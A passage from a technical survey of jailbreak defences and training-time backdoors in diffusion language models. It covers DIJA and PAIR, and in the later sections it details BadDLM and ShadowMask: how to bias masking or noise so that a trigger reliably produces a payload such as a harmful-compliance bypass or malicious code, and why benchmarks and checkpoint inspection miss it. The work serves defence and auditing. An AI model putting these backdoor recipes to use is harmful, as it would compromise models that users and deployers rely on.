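The gap between the last two columns shows what the contaminated starting states add. It is very large for planted tokens, and it also appears for PAIR and Crescendo, which only change the prompt. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that any successful attack has to produce harmful words at some step, which gives the retrained model another chance to recognise them. The contaminated states add almost nothing against ReNeLLM, which disguises the request so well that the words never look harmful on the surface.

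The method worked less well on MMaDA, which had no prior safety training. Planting sixteen tokens still produced harmful answers 34.3% of the time, DIJA did so 70.0% of the time, and ReNeLLM succeeded slightly more often than before.

LLaDA's average accuracy over eleven benchmarks barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%, but some individual scores fell. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, or about eight fewer problems solved. Accuracy on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, fell by 2.8 points on LLaDA and 4.3 on LLaDA 1.5. None of the eleven benchmarks measures refusal of harmless requests, so a deployer would have to test that separately.

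Training also takes more work than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model must finish denoising an answer before the reward model can score it. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a supervised version might train faster, but someone would first have to write a safe ending for each contaminated state.

### A refusal signal for every blank

*A2D*, short for any-order, any-step defence, reaches a similar goal with the standard training objective and one changed target. The training program masks a harmful answer at a random rate, as usual. The model must then predict the end-of-text token at every blank instead of the missing word:

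$$y_i^{*}=\begin{cases}\text{end-of-text token} & \text{if the training answer is harmful}\\ y_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $y_i$ is the original word at blank position $i$, and $y_i^{*}$ is the word the model learns to put there. If half the words of a harmful answer are visible, the model learns to fill the other half with end-of-text tokens, wherever the blanks are. Because the masking rate and positions are random, the training examples resemble every stage of denoising and every order of filling, and training never requires running the sampler. A second group of examples, which pairs harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe ones, keeps the original words as targets so that the model does not learn to output end-of-text tokens for every request. The training set has 30,000 examples from BeaverTails.

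The end-of-text token suits this role because models already use it as padding and produce long runs of it. In a comparison of possible signals, LLaDA scored 63.2 on MMLU with the end-of-text token, but between 55.3 and 60.5 when the signal was a common word, a rare word or a symbol it had not been trained on.

On HarmBench, A2D lowered DIJA's success rate from 82.9% to 1.3% on LLaDA and from 84.4% to 0.0% on Dream. It was less effective against attacks through the prompt, lowering PAIR's success rate on LLaDA from 77.5% to 12.3% and ReNeLLM's from 56.5% to 16.7%. Averaged over five tests, including plain requests, the success rate dropped from 60.2% to 6.8%. A harder test gave the model a harmful answer with one sentence missing. Dream never filled in the sentence after A2D training, while Dream models with other kinds of safety training did so more than 60% of the time.

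The claim about order also mostly holds. Across five ways of choosing which blank to fill next, DIJA never exceeded 1.3% on the retrained LLaDA. PAIR varied more, from 8.8% with right-to-left filling to 22.5% with left-to-right filling. The left-to-right result matters because many deployed systems generate blocks in that order.

Retraining with A2D had little effect on performance in ordinary tasks. LLaDA's score went from 66.6 to 66.2 in general knowledge, from 41.4 to 40.6 in mathematics and from 32.6 to 35.0 in coding. The retrained models complied with every harmless prompt in XSTest. On 70 longer requests that sound harmful but are safe, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, a drop of six requests, while LLaDA 1.5's rose by about the same number. The sample is too small to tell whether A2D makes a model more cautious.

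Before committing any token, the sampler can also check the end-of-text probability at the first blank and stop if it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 refused harmful requests about 6 times faster and wrongly refused 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. At 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more mistakes. Ordinary answers take as long as before.

A2D refuses silently, so the user sees an empty or broken-off answer unless the service adds a message. Keyword scoring would count an empty answer as a successful attack. Any detector that looks for words of apology, such as the one from Bach and colleagues, would need a new word list.

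### Teaching the middle of the answer to refuse

Xie, Song and Luo chose a narrower target. In *Where to Start Alignment?* (2026), they introduce MOSA, or middle-token safety alignment, which trains LLaDA to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of its answer to a harmful request. Each training step picks one refusal sentence $s^{+}$ and one harmful sentence $s^{-}$ from prepared sets, and tries each at every starting position $k$ in that window. The reward compares their best placements:

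$$\text{reward}=\max_{k}\log p(s^{+}\text{ at }k)-\max_{k}\log p(s^{-}\text{ at }k)$$

The reward is high if the refusal fits well somewhere in the window and the harmful sentence fits badly everywhere. A penalty for drifting from the original model protects the trained model's ordinary abilities. Each refusal sentence also contains an end token, which limits how much harmful text can follow if an attacker already controls the opening.

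MOSA uses by far the least compute of the retraining methods with published figures. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two A100 graphics processors, because MOSA updates only a small set of added weights. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 32.8% to 30.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

Xie and colleagues tested eight attacks that use only the prompt. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, these attacks succeeded between 65% and 80% of the time against the original LLaDA and between 4% and 14% after MOSA training. They succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time against a control model trained the same way but on the opening tokens. The MOSA model is still weak against attacks that hide the request in metaphor or spread it over innocent-looking questions, which Xie and colleagues attribute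 to too few disguised requests in the training data.

Some successful defences produce odd answers. The text can begin by complying, switch to a refusal in the middle and then become incoherent. The attack has failed, but a provider may still not want to show such an answer to a user.

### Committing a refusal before it fades

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether refusal words became likely during denoising even when the model went on to give a harmful answer. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the most likely prediction for some early position at some step, but the sampler committed such a word in only 4% of them. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps before commitment in safe answers, compared with 7 in unsafe ones.

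Their defence, refusal-aware early commitment (RAEC), keeps the signal while it is there. It acts only on the first eight steps and the first eight positions. At each blank in that region, the sampler adds up the probability of refusal words, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of words that signal compliance, $m_{\text{cmp}}$. It then checks two inequalities:

$$m_{\text{ref}}\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{\text{ref}}\ge m_{\text{cmp}}+0.001$$

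The threshold $\tau$ is 0.00589 for LLaDA, a level that refusal words rarely reach on harmless coding tasks. At least one refusal word must also be among the ten most likely candidates. If these conditions hold for three steps in a row, the sampler commits the most likely refusal word, at most twice per answer.

A refusal probability of 0.8% would therefore be enough if it stayed above the probability of compliance for three steps, even though the usual confidence rule would ignore it. The method needs no retraining or extra runs of the network because it reuses the sampler's existing predictions. It relies on the sampler keeping committed tokens, which self-correcting samplers may not do.

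The gains are modest. The rate of harmful answers to HarmBench requests fell from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% on Dream. The PAIR attack's success rate on LLaDA fell from 48% to 36%. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a news classification task changed by half a percentage point or less.

With RAEC, DIJA's success rate against LLaDA on JailbreakBench fell from 8% to 6%, a difference of two requests. Two human evaluators saw larger drops, from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%. The low starting figure is a more serious problem, because Yamabe and Sakuma measured 83% for the same attack, model and test set with the same type of judge, Llama Guard 3. Wang, Shi and colleagues probably ran a much weaker version of DIJA, so their result gives little reason to expect protection against the full attack. RAEC also examines only blanks, so it cannot insert a refusal if an attacker has already filled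 the opening positions.

RAEC's results also depend on how many steps and positions it acts on. When it acted on the first 16 steps or more, DIJA succeeded 8% of the time, the same rate as without the defence. Changing the number of positions from eight to four or 64 lowered accuracy on the news task by about five points. A deployer using a different step count or block length would need to tune these settings again.

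### Randomising early choices and repairing the first block

DiffuGuard, from Li and colleagues, also works without retraining and has two parts. One adds chance to the remasking rule. The sampler still prefers confident predictions, but it ranks each candidate by a mixture of confidence and a random number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}_i=(1-\alpha_n)\,\text{confidence}_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

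Here $R_i$ is the random number for position $i$, $n$ is the current step and $N$ is the total number of steps. The random share $\alpha_n$ starts at $\alpha_0$ and shrinks to zero by the last step, so choices are most random early on and depend only on confidence by the end. This limits the loss of quality that fully random remasking causes.

In a hypothetical example, a word of agreement has confidence 0.9, a word of refusal at another position has 0.8, and the sampler will keep only one of them. Under the usual rule, it always keeps the word of agreement. With $\alpha_n$ at 0.4, it keeps the refusal whenever the refusal's random number exceeds the other word's by more than 0.15, which happens about 36% of the time.

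The other part checks the prompt and repairs the answer. Before generation, the program runs the network on the bare harmful request and records its average internal state. It compares this with the state for the full prompt, including whatever the attacker has wrapped around the request, by computing one minus the cosine similarity of the two states, which is near zero when they agree. If this value exceeds a threshold, the program masks a random part of the first finished block and refills it, forbidding the words that were there before.

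In an ablation on LLaDA, Li and colleagues removed one part at a time and found that the two parts helped against different attacks. With both parts, DIJA's success rate fell from 98.7% to 51.9%. It stayed at 51.9% without the random remasking, but rose to 98.1% without the audit and repair. For WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the random remasking accounted for the whole drop, from 24.0% to 21.0%.

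The audit is therefore the most important part of the defence against planted text, but it assumes that the original request can be told apart from the attack, which may not be true in use. In an experiment, the tester knows which words belong to each. A live service receives them as one prompt and would need a reliable way to separate them.

Across four models and six tests, DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. Li and colleagues report a lower figure of 14.7% in their abstract, but that result also includes a safety reminder in the system prompt. On LLaDA, the reminder alone did about as well as DiffuGuard alone, with averages of 30.4% and 31.1%, although the reminder had almost no effect on DIJA. On Dream, the rate was 7.6% with DiffuGuard alone and slightly higher with the reminder added. A provider should therefore try the reminder first, since it only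 requires a change to the system prompt, and then measure what DiffuGuard adds.

Li and colleagues report negligible slowdown and no significant loss on MMLU, GSM8K or HumanEval. The audit runs the network one extra time, which adds less than 1% to the work for an answer that takes 128 steps. For a fast sampler that writes 128 tokens in six or seven runs, the extra run adds about 15%, not counting any repair.

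In May 2026, *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* combined remasking with steering, which usually means shifting a network's internal activity during generation.

### How the defences compare

All figures in the table are for LLaDA, and arrows run from the undefended to the defended model.

| Defence | Retraining | Where it acts | Attack success | DIJA | Clean utility | Added time per answer |
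|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery alignment | Yes | Partly filled answers at a range of steps | 88.7% → 8.3% with 16 planted tokens | 92.0% → 35.7% | Average of 11 benchmarks 52.2 → 52.6, HumanEval 22.0 → 17.1 | None |
| A2D | Yes | Every blank at every masking rate | 60.2% → 6.8%, average of five tests | 82.9% → 1.3% | Knowledge 66.6 → 66.2, mathematics 41.4 → 40.6 | None, and refusals can be faster |
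| MOSA | Yes | Positions 20 to 60 | 73% → 7%, average of eight prompt attacks | 92.0% → 86.7%, measured by Yamabe and Sakuma | GSM8K 69.8 → 68.3, HumanEval 32.8 → 30.4 | None |
| RAEC | No | Sampler, in the first 8 steps and 8 positions | 28.8% → 23.3% on HarmBench | 8.0% → 6.0% | GSM8K 54.7 → 54.4 | No extra network runs |
| DiffuGuard | No | Sampler at each step, then the first block | 47.1% → 31.1%, average of six tests | 98.7% → 51.9% | No significant loss reported | One extra network run, plus repair steps |

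The undefended figures for DIJA range from 8% to nearly 99%, because the researchers used different requests, judges and settings. The change within a row is therefore more informative than a comparison of final figures between rows. Even so, A2D has the best published result against text planted in the answer. Recovery alignment comes next, with more detailed measurements of how protection weakens as the planted text grows.

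A combination of defences needs its own test. RAEC looks for wording such as an apology, but a model trained with A2D refuses with end-of-text tokens. RAEC would therefore find little to commit, and the two could easily fail to work together.

### Whether to anchor safety in the first tokens, the middle or every step

Xie and colleagues argue for focusing safety training on the middle of the answer, partly because of an experiment with LLaDA. For 100 harmful questions, they fixed a short phrase at the first, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token of the model's answer. The later the phrase appeared, the more often the answer was harmful. The model often turned back to a refusal when the phrase was at the start, but tended to abandon a refusal it had already begun when the phrase was in the middle.

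However, the phrases differed in wording as well as position. Those at the start expressed agreement, while those in the middle announced a next step. In Yamabe and Sakuma's single-word test, words that announce a next step lowered LLaDA's refusal probability more than most words of agreement did, so the middle phrases may have been stronger regardless of position.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found the opposite when they varied only the position of the phrase. They planted the same phrase of compliance in 128-token answers before denoising began. They also planted a refusal in the base version of LLaDA, which has no safety training. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

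| Position of the planted phrase | Compliance, LLaDA | Compliance, Dream | Refusal, LLaDA base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3 | 1.9 | 86.3 |
| Start | 93.9 | 74.1 | 7.7 |
| About token 16 | 71.9 | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| About token 32 | 51.1 | 20.5 | 35.1 |
| About token 64 | 38.3 | 5.1 | 35.5 |
| About token 96 | 29.7 | 5.1 | 41.9 |

A phrase that is present from the start of denoising has the most effect at the opening of the answer. But on LLaDA, a phrase placed three-quarters of the way through still raised the share of harmful answers from about 1% to 30%, so a defence that protects only the opening leaves a large weakness. Dream was much less sensitive to phrases in late positions.

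The step at which the sampler commits a word matters separately from the word's position. Wang, Shi and colleagues let the sampler commit a single refusal word at a chosen step if the model already ranked that word most likely at some position. This reduced harmful answers when done at the earliest steps but had little effect after about step 8. In normal use, timing and position are hard to separate because these models mostly fill an answer from left to right. When Xie and colleagues recorded which positions LLaDA filled over 32 steps, the average position rose almost linearly.

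This ordering gives Xie and colleagues a better argument for training the middle of the answer, which is that the middle is harder to control through the prompt than the opening. Using GCG, they forced a chosen phrase into the opening of LLaDA's answer in 33% of attempts, but into the 30th position in only 2%. In the control for their main experiment, attacks succeeded roughly 30% of the time after training on the opening and 7% after the same training on the middle. Training the middle does appear to help against an attacker limited to prompts.

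The case for covering every step comes from measuring how long safety training affects a model. *A2D* compared safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the base model while both filled in the same harmful answers to 150 requests. At each step, the comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next position to be filled:

$$D=\sum_{v}p_{\text{safe}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

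The sum runs over all words $v$ in the vocabulary. $D$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. $D$ was high in the first steps and then fell sharply, whether the sampler filled in the answer from left to right, by confidence or at random. Once enough of a harmful answer was in place, the safety-trained model predicted much the same words as the one without safety training. After A2D training, $D$ stayed high throughout.

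The planting tests measure where a given phrase has the most influence, and the best-supported answer is the opening at an early step. The GCG tests instead measure where a prompt has the least influence, and their results favour the middle. Neither set of tests identifies a place that is safe to leave unprotected, because an attacker who can edit the answer can choose where to edit it. Training that covers all positions and a wide range of masking rates is the better defence against such an attacker, and the results for planted text in A2D and recovery alignment support this. Concentrating on the opening makes more sense for sampler changes like RAEC, which have to be applied at a particular moment.

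### Testing against the next level of access

MOSA's measured protection depends on the access that testers assume an attacker has. Xie and colleagues considered attackers who can send unlimited prompts but do nothing else. When they adapted three such attacks to target the middle of the answer instead of the opening, success rates stayed between 4% and 5%. Yamabe and Sakuma then trained LLaDA with MOSA and tested an attacker who can also plant text in the model's answers. With sixteen planted tokens, the model gave harmful answers 79.7% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the original model, so little of the protection remained.

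A2D withstands planted text far better. But in April 2026, *Re-Mask and Redirect* reported that interfering with the denoising trajectory succeeded more often against LLaDA with A2D training (89.9%) than against the undefended model (76.1%). Each model was tested on 159 requests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A defence can therefore make a model more vulnerable to an attacker who gains access to it.

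A deployer should test each defence against an attacker with one more level of access than the service intends to give. For a chat service, the tester should start from partly filled answers as well as from prompts. For an infilling service, the tester should be able to alter the text between steps. The deployer should also run every test on the undefended model, since a reversal like the one for A2D shows up only in that comparison.

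The result for A2D matters only where an attacker can change the intermediate text. Hosted chat and infilling services prevent this as long as only the provider runs the sampler, but anyone who downloads published weights can do it. An organisation that runs an open model for its own staff can also prevent it if the software around the model does not let users run their own code between steps.

Some services fall between these cases. Inception's Mercury 2 has an option that streams unfinished text to the customer while the model works, and *Re-Mask and Redirect* treats this as exposed attack surface. Seeing the unfinished text does not let an attacker change it, but it could show how close a failed prompt came to working, so a provider that does not need the feature has a reason to turn it off.

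The choice of defence should depend on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. RAEC and DiffuGuard exist only in the sampler, so they protect a hosted service but are lost when someone runs the weights with different software. A2D, MOSA and recovery alignment are built into the weights, so they are the only options among these for a developer who publishes a model. Even they may not survive further training by someone who downloads it. Wang, Shi and colleagues say their own work leaves the question of hostile fine-tuning open.

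## How a hidden payload is planted during training

An attacker plants a backdoor by teaching the model a rarely triggered rule while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. Plain data poisoning, which only adds altered examples to the training data, is less reliable with masked diffusion models because random masking during training makes the rule harder to learn.

Two attacks from May 2026 plant a hidden payload by changing how the training program masks text. BadDLM (Zhai et al.) masks the payload more often than the words around it, while ShadowMask (Cao et al.) uses the trigger itself as a second kind of mask. Both attacks require control of the training run.

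### Why random masking dilutes a planted association

During training, a left-to-right model predicts every word of an answer on every pass. It therefore has to predict the first word of a payload before any of the payload is visible, so the trigger is the best clue. A masked diffusion model predicts only the words that happen to be masked on that pass.

Suppose a poisoned answer contains a ten-word payload. At a masking rate of 20%, two of those words are masked on average, and the network can guess them from the eight still visible, so it learns little about the trigger. Random masks that cover all ten words are the most useful, because generation also starts with the whole payload masked. At a masking rate of 50%, about one mask in 1,000 covers them all. Over LLaDA's full range of masking rates, one in 11 does.

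Zhai and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary training chooses masks without regard to where the payload is, which spreads the signal thinly over many masking patterns. They add that learning to fill blanks in any order makes these models generalise strongly, which may further weaken a rare pairing.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Cao and colleagues varied the payload's length in a small model, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. Plain poisoning worked 88% to 98% of the time for a five-token payload but only 24% to 53% of the time for a 36-token one. Dilution would explain this drop, since random masking rarely blanks all of a long payload, though a longer payload is also harder to reproduce exactly. But dilution is only part of the explanation, because plain poisoning almost never worked for a single-token payload, which random masking blanks half the time.

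### BadDLM: masking the payload more often

BadDLM marks the positions in each poisoned answer that carry the payload. Clean examples have no marked positions, so training on them is unchanged. For poisoned examples, Zhai and colleagues begin by giving more weight to random masks that blank more of the payload. If a mask blanks $k$ payload positions, its loss gets a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda k}$, scaled so that the average weight is 1. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strong this weighting is, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

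They then prove that this weighting is equivalent, on average, to leaving the loss alone and blanking the payload positions more often. If $r$ is the ordinary masking rate and $r_\lambda$ the new rate for payload positions, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(r_\lambda)=\operatorname{logit}(r)+\lambda,\qquad\text{where}\quad \operatorname{logit}(r)=\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so adding $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of a blank by $e^\lambda$. At a masking rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. With $\lambda=1$, they become 2.72 to 1, and the masking rate rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. All other positions keep the ordinary rate.

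| Ordinary masking rate | Rate for payload positions with λ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |

An example with a single payload position shows why the two methods agree. At a masking rate of 50%, the position is masked in half of the draws and visible in the other half. With $\lambda=1$, the scaled weights are 1.46 for the masked draws and 0.54 for the visible ones. The masked draws then contribute 0.5 × 1.46, or 73% of the total weight, just as they would if they made up 73% of equally weighted draws. With several payload positions, the weight is a product of one factor per position, so the same calculation holds for each position separately.

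Zhai and colleagues use the masking version because unequal weights can make training unstable. For the ten-word payload above, setting $\lambda=1$ raises the share of draws that blank every payload word from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 5.

### How well BadDLM works

Zhai and colleagues tested four kinds of payload on LLaDA and Dream at a 10% poisoning rate. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, with LLaDA first and Dream second. Poisoned preference training teaches the model to prefer poisoned answers over benign ones.

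| Payload | Untouched model | Plain poisoned fine-tuning | Poisoned preference training | BadDLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name | 2.7 / 5.8 | 38.5 / 45.1 | 72.8 / 69.6 | 91.2 / 94.1 |
| Hostile tone | 0 / 0 | 42.4 / 48.9 | 69.8 / 67.5 | 94.5 / 93.2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 1.2 / 3.8 | 48.4 / 52.4 | 65.2 / 63.8 | 91.8 / 91.3 |
| Malicious code | 0 / 0 | 52.4 / 53.8 | 76.4 / 70.9 | 94.8 / 90.5 |

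BadDLM roughly doubled the success rate of plain poisoning. Poisoned preference training lowered the MMLU score by 0.9 to 1.4 points, while BadDLM left it almost unchanged. The attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time when Zhai and colleagues updated all of LLaDA's weights instead of only a small set of added weights.

The main results used a larger $\lambda$ than the worked example. With $\lambda=1$, success on LLaDA ranged from 54% to 87%, depending on the payload. Raising $\lambda$ much further was counterproductive. At the strongest setting tested, the refusal bypass worked only 69.5% of the time, and the MMLU score fell by as much as 2.7 points for one payload. An attacker who sets $\lambda$ too high might therefore cause a visible loss of quality, which a more careful choice can avoid.

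The brand-name backdoor depended on the topic as well as the trigger. In one example, the model promoted the brand when asked about shoes but answered normally when asked about dinner, although both questions contained the trigger. A tester who guessed the trigger but asked about the wrong subject would have missed the backdoor. The refusal bypass did not need harmful answers in its training data, so searching that data for dangerous content could miss it.

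### ShadowMask: the trigger as a second kind of blank

ShadowMask changes what counts as noise. For poisoned examples, Cao and colleagues replace the usual end state, in which every position holds a mask token, with a mixture of two symbols:

$$\pi'=\gamma\,g+(1-\gamma)\,m$$

Here $m$ is the mask token, $g$ is the trigger, and $\gamma$ is the trigger's share of the noise. If $\gamma$ is 0.4 and half the text has turned to noise, each position has a 50% chance of keeping its word, a 20% chance of holding the trigger and a 30% chance of holding the mask token. Clean examples keep the ordinary end state, with $\gamma=0$.

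The loss on poisoned examples also changes, so that the network must predict the original word wherever the trigger has replaced it, as well as at masked positions. The poisoned texts contain the payload, so the network learns to turn the trigger into the payload just as it learns to turn blanks into ordinary text. Plain poisoning gives the network much less to learn from, because each example contains the trigger once and the noise consists only of mask tokens.

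The attacker needs to alter the noise only during training. In the tests, the answer started fully masked as usual, and a single trigger in the input activated the payload. A provider could therefore run a backdoored checkpoint with its own trusted sampler and still be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to image generation, where the first backdoors in diffusion models also came from altering the process that adds noise.

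### How well ShadowMask works

Cao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 139 million parameters, less than a fiftieth of LLaDA's size. They trained it on each of two text collections with each of two trigger-payload pairs, which gives four settings. An attack counted as successful only if the output began with the exact payload. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four settings, in per cent.

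| Training stage | Poisoning rate | ShadowMask | Plain poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 78.9–100 | 0–9.4 |
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 100 | 63.3–93.4 |
| Pretraining | 1% | 92.9–100 | 71.9–93.4 |
| Pretraining | 2.5% | 100 | 85.9–98.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1% | 34.4–90.0 | 0–0.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5% | 88.3–97.7 | 0–37.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 90.2–100 | 1.6–84.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.5% | 91.0–98.0 | 41.0–91.4 |

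With one poisoned example in 1,000, ShadowMask reached at least 98.8% in three of the four pretraining settings and 78.9% in the fourth. It needed more poison when the attacker started from a clean model and fine-tuned only part of it. Small differences in the table mean little, because results probably vary between training runs. In one setting, plain poisoning dropped from 93% to 72% when the poisoning rate doubled. These results come from one extreme of the mixture, so they don't show how well intermediate mixtures work.

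The backdoored models produced slightly less natural text. At the lowest poisoning rate in pretraining, their perplexity was between 12.2 and 12.7, compared with 11.2 to 11.7 for clean models. Some of this gap may exist because Cao and colleagues trained the clean models for longer.

Changing the number of denoising steps did not help the defender. One backdoored model produced the payload every time at every setting from 32 to 1,024 steps. Fewer steps only made its ordinary text worse.

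On LLaDA, ShadowMask succeeded 100% of the time. Another language model graded the backdoored model's answers to 256 ordinary questions, and 82.0% passed, compared with 85.3% after clean fine-tuning. The difference is about eight questions, which is too small to rule out chance. A deployer would also rarely have a cleanly fine-tuned version of the downloaded model for comparison.

Cao and colleagues did not test plain poisoning on LLaDA, so their evidence that ShadowMask is stronger comes only from the small model. For larger text models, the best comparison is between BadDLM and plain poisoning.

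In November, Wang and colleagues planted ShadowMask in LLaDA, Dream, MMaDA and the small version of LLaDA2.0, using eight trigger-payload pairs on each. Average success rates were between 96% and 99%. They also tested the eight published BadDLM checkpoints with a new judge and found rates between 87% and 100%. These results extend the earlier findings to more models, but they are not an independent replication because the team includes researchers from both original studies.

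### Whether poisoned data is enough on its own

Cao and colleagues describe standard data poisoning as ineffective against masked diffusion models. Three months earlier, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) had reported nearly the opposite in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, known as DiSP after the defence it proposes. They tested LLaDA-V and LaViDa, two models that answer questions about images, with an attacker who could change only the training data. The backdoors activated on 90% to 98.5% of images with the trigger and at most 2.5% of images without it.

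The disagreement matters because, if poisoned data alone is enough to plant a payload, an attacker can publish a dataset and wait for someone to train on it. However, the experiments differ in several ways.

| Study | Plain poisoning success | Poisoning rate | Trigger | Payload | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, pretraining | 0–9% / 86–98% | 0.1% / 2.5% | One word | A fixed instruction or command, matched exactly | The whole small model |
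| Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning | 0–1% / 41–91% | 0.1% / 2.5% | One word | The same | Part of the small model |
| Zhai and colleagues | 38–54% | 10% | One word | Brand, tone, refusal bypass or code | A small set of added weights |
| Wan and colleagues | 90–98.5% | 20%, or 40% in one case | A visible patch in the image | A refusal, a short fixed text, or a dog described as a boat | Only the part that passes image information to the language model |

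The poisoning rate explains much of the gap. Cao and colleagues' own model produced the payload 86% to 98% of the time when 2.5% of its pretraining data was poisoned. Their description of plain poisoning as ineffective therefore fits only the lowest rates and some of the fine-tuning runs. Wan and colleagues found that low rates did not reliably plant the object-swapping backdoor in LaViDa, so they poisoned 40% of the data for that test.

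But the poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because plain poisoning did worse than BadDLM at every rate Zhai and colleagues tested on LLaDA, from 1% to 20%. The number of poisoned examples does not explain the gap either, since Wan and colleagues needed about 200 in their refusal and fixed-text tests, roughly half as many as Zhai and colleagues used.

The trigger may matter more. A patch that looks the same in every poisoned image stands out. The language model itself did not change during training, so the component that passes it the image presumably learned to turn the patch into an input that already leads to the payload. Wan and colleagues also repeated their small training set more often, which gives more chances to learn a rare pairing. The type of payload seems less important. Two of theirs were simple fixed responses, but so were the brand name and the malicious code that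 plain poisoning planted only about half the time in LLaDA and Dream. None of the three studies compared an image trigger with a text trigger in the same model, so it remains uncertain how much each factor contributes.

The results suggest that altered masking makes a backdoor reliable with little poisoned data, but plain poisoning can also succeed if the attacker supplies a large enough share of the data. This is easiest when the fine-tuning set is small, since 200 examples are 20% of a set of 1,000. A deployer who fine-tunes on a small public dataset should therefore treat it as a possible source of backdoors, even if the training code is trustworthy.

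### What a training audit can show

An auditor who can read the training code has a good chance of finding either masking attack, because both require instructions that ordinary training does not. BadDLM's code must identify the payload positions and give them a different masking rate. ShadowMask's code must insert something other than the mask token as noise and include those positions in the loss. Both programs must also treat poisoned and clean examples differently.

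None of these features is proof of an attack, since legitimate training can include similar ones.

| What the code does | Legitimate reason | What would be suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Masks some positions more than others | Instruction tuning leaves the prompt visible and masks only the answer | The rate rises for particular words of an answer, or only when the prompt contains a certain word |
| Uses noise other than the mask token | DiffusionGemma starts from random words | One particular word serves as noise, and only in some examples |
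| Weights the loss unevenly | LLaDA's loss divides by the masking rate | The weight depends on which words of the answer are blank |
| Changes the words the model must predict | A2D replaces harmful words with the end-of-text token | The replacement depends on an unexplained word in the prompt |

A rule that flagged every departure from uniform masking would flag nearly all instruction tuning and some safety training. It is more useful to check what the departure depends on. Legitimate code usually distinguishes broad categories that the developer can explain, such as prompt and answer or harmful and harmless, while a special case for one word is much harder to justify.

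The theorem behind BadDLM shows that weighting the loss has the same average effect as changing the masks, so an attacker can leave the masking function untouched and put the bias in the loss. A log of the masks would then show nothing unusual, so an auditor has to read both the masking code and the loss code.

If the attacker altered the masks, a log of them can help only if it is detailed enough. Suppose 10% of the answers are poisoned and the payload makes up 10% of the words in each. With $\lambda=1$ and masking rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, payload words are masked 66% of the time instead of 50%. The average over all answer words rises only from 50% to about 50.2%, which an auditor would easily overlook. Grouping the log by word or phrase would make the difference much clearer, because the payload recurs across the poisoned examples.

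Even a thorough code review can miss a backdoor. Plain poisoning uses normal training code, so only inspecting the data could reveal it. The published code may also differ from the code the developer ran. A deployer with the data and enough computing power can avoid this second problem by repeating the fine-tuning with trusted code and using the resulting model instead of the downloaded one. This protects against a tampered masking process, but not against poisoned data or a backdoor already in the base model.

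### What the checkpoint alone does not reveal

Most people who download a model get only the checkpoint, and its weights contain no record of how the training program masked the text. Comparing the weights with the base model's would show that they have changed, but any fine-tuning changes them. Inspecting the vocabulary may not help either, because an existing word can serve as the trigger.

Benchmarks other than MMLU do not reveal the backdoor either. Zhai and colleagues tested the backdoored models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. No score fell by more than 0.2 points on LLaDA or Dream, which on HumanEval would be about a third of one problem.

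Ordinary use also rarely reveals the backdoor. Wang and colleagues ran the backdoored models on prompts without the trigger and counted how often the payload appeared. The average rate was 0% on all four models for ShadowMask and at most 4% for BadDLM's brand, tone and code payloads.

The refusal bypass was a partial exception, because the backdoored LLaDA complied with 18% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's own weaknesses rather than the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues measured only 1.2% for unmodified LLaDA, but they used a different judge, so we can't tell from these figures whether the attack also weakened ordinary refusals. A deployer can check this by running the same refusal test on the download and the original model. A large difference would be a reason to reject the download, but a small one would not prove it safe, since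 the backdoored Dream complied with only 3% of harmful requests until the trigger appeared.

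## Detecting a trigger before the answer is written

If a check detects that a prompt contains a trigger before the sampler commits any words, the payload never appears. UNMASK, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, performs this check for masked diffusion models by running the network once on altered copies of the prompt.

UNMASK can only examine prompts that reach it. Checking a downloaded model for a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger is harder, and the methods that work for left-to-right models and image generators do not yet have a tested equivalent for diffusion language models.

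### Why older detectors transfer badly

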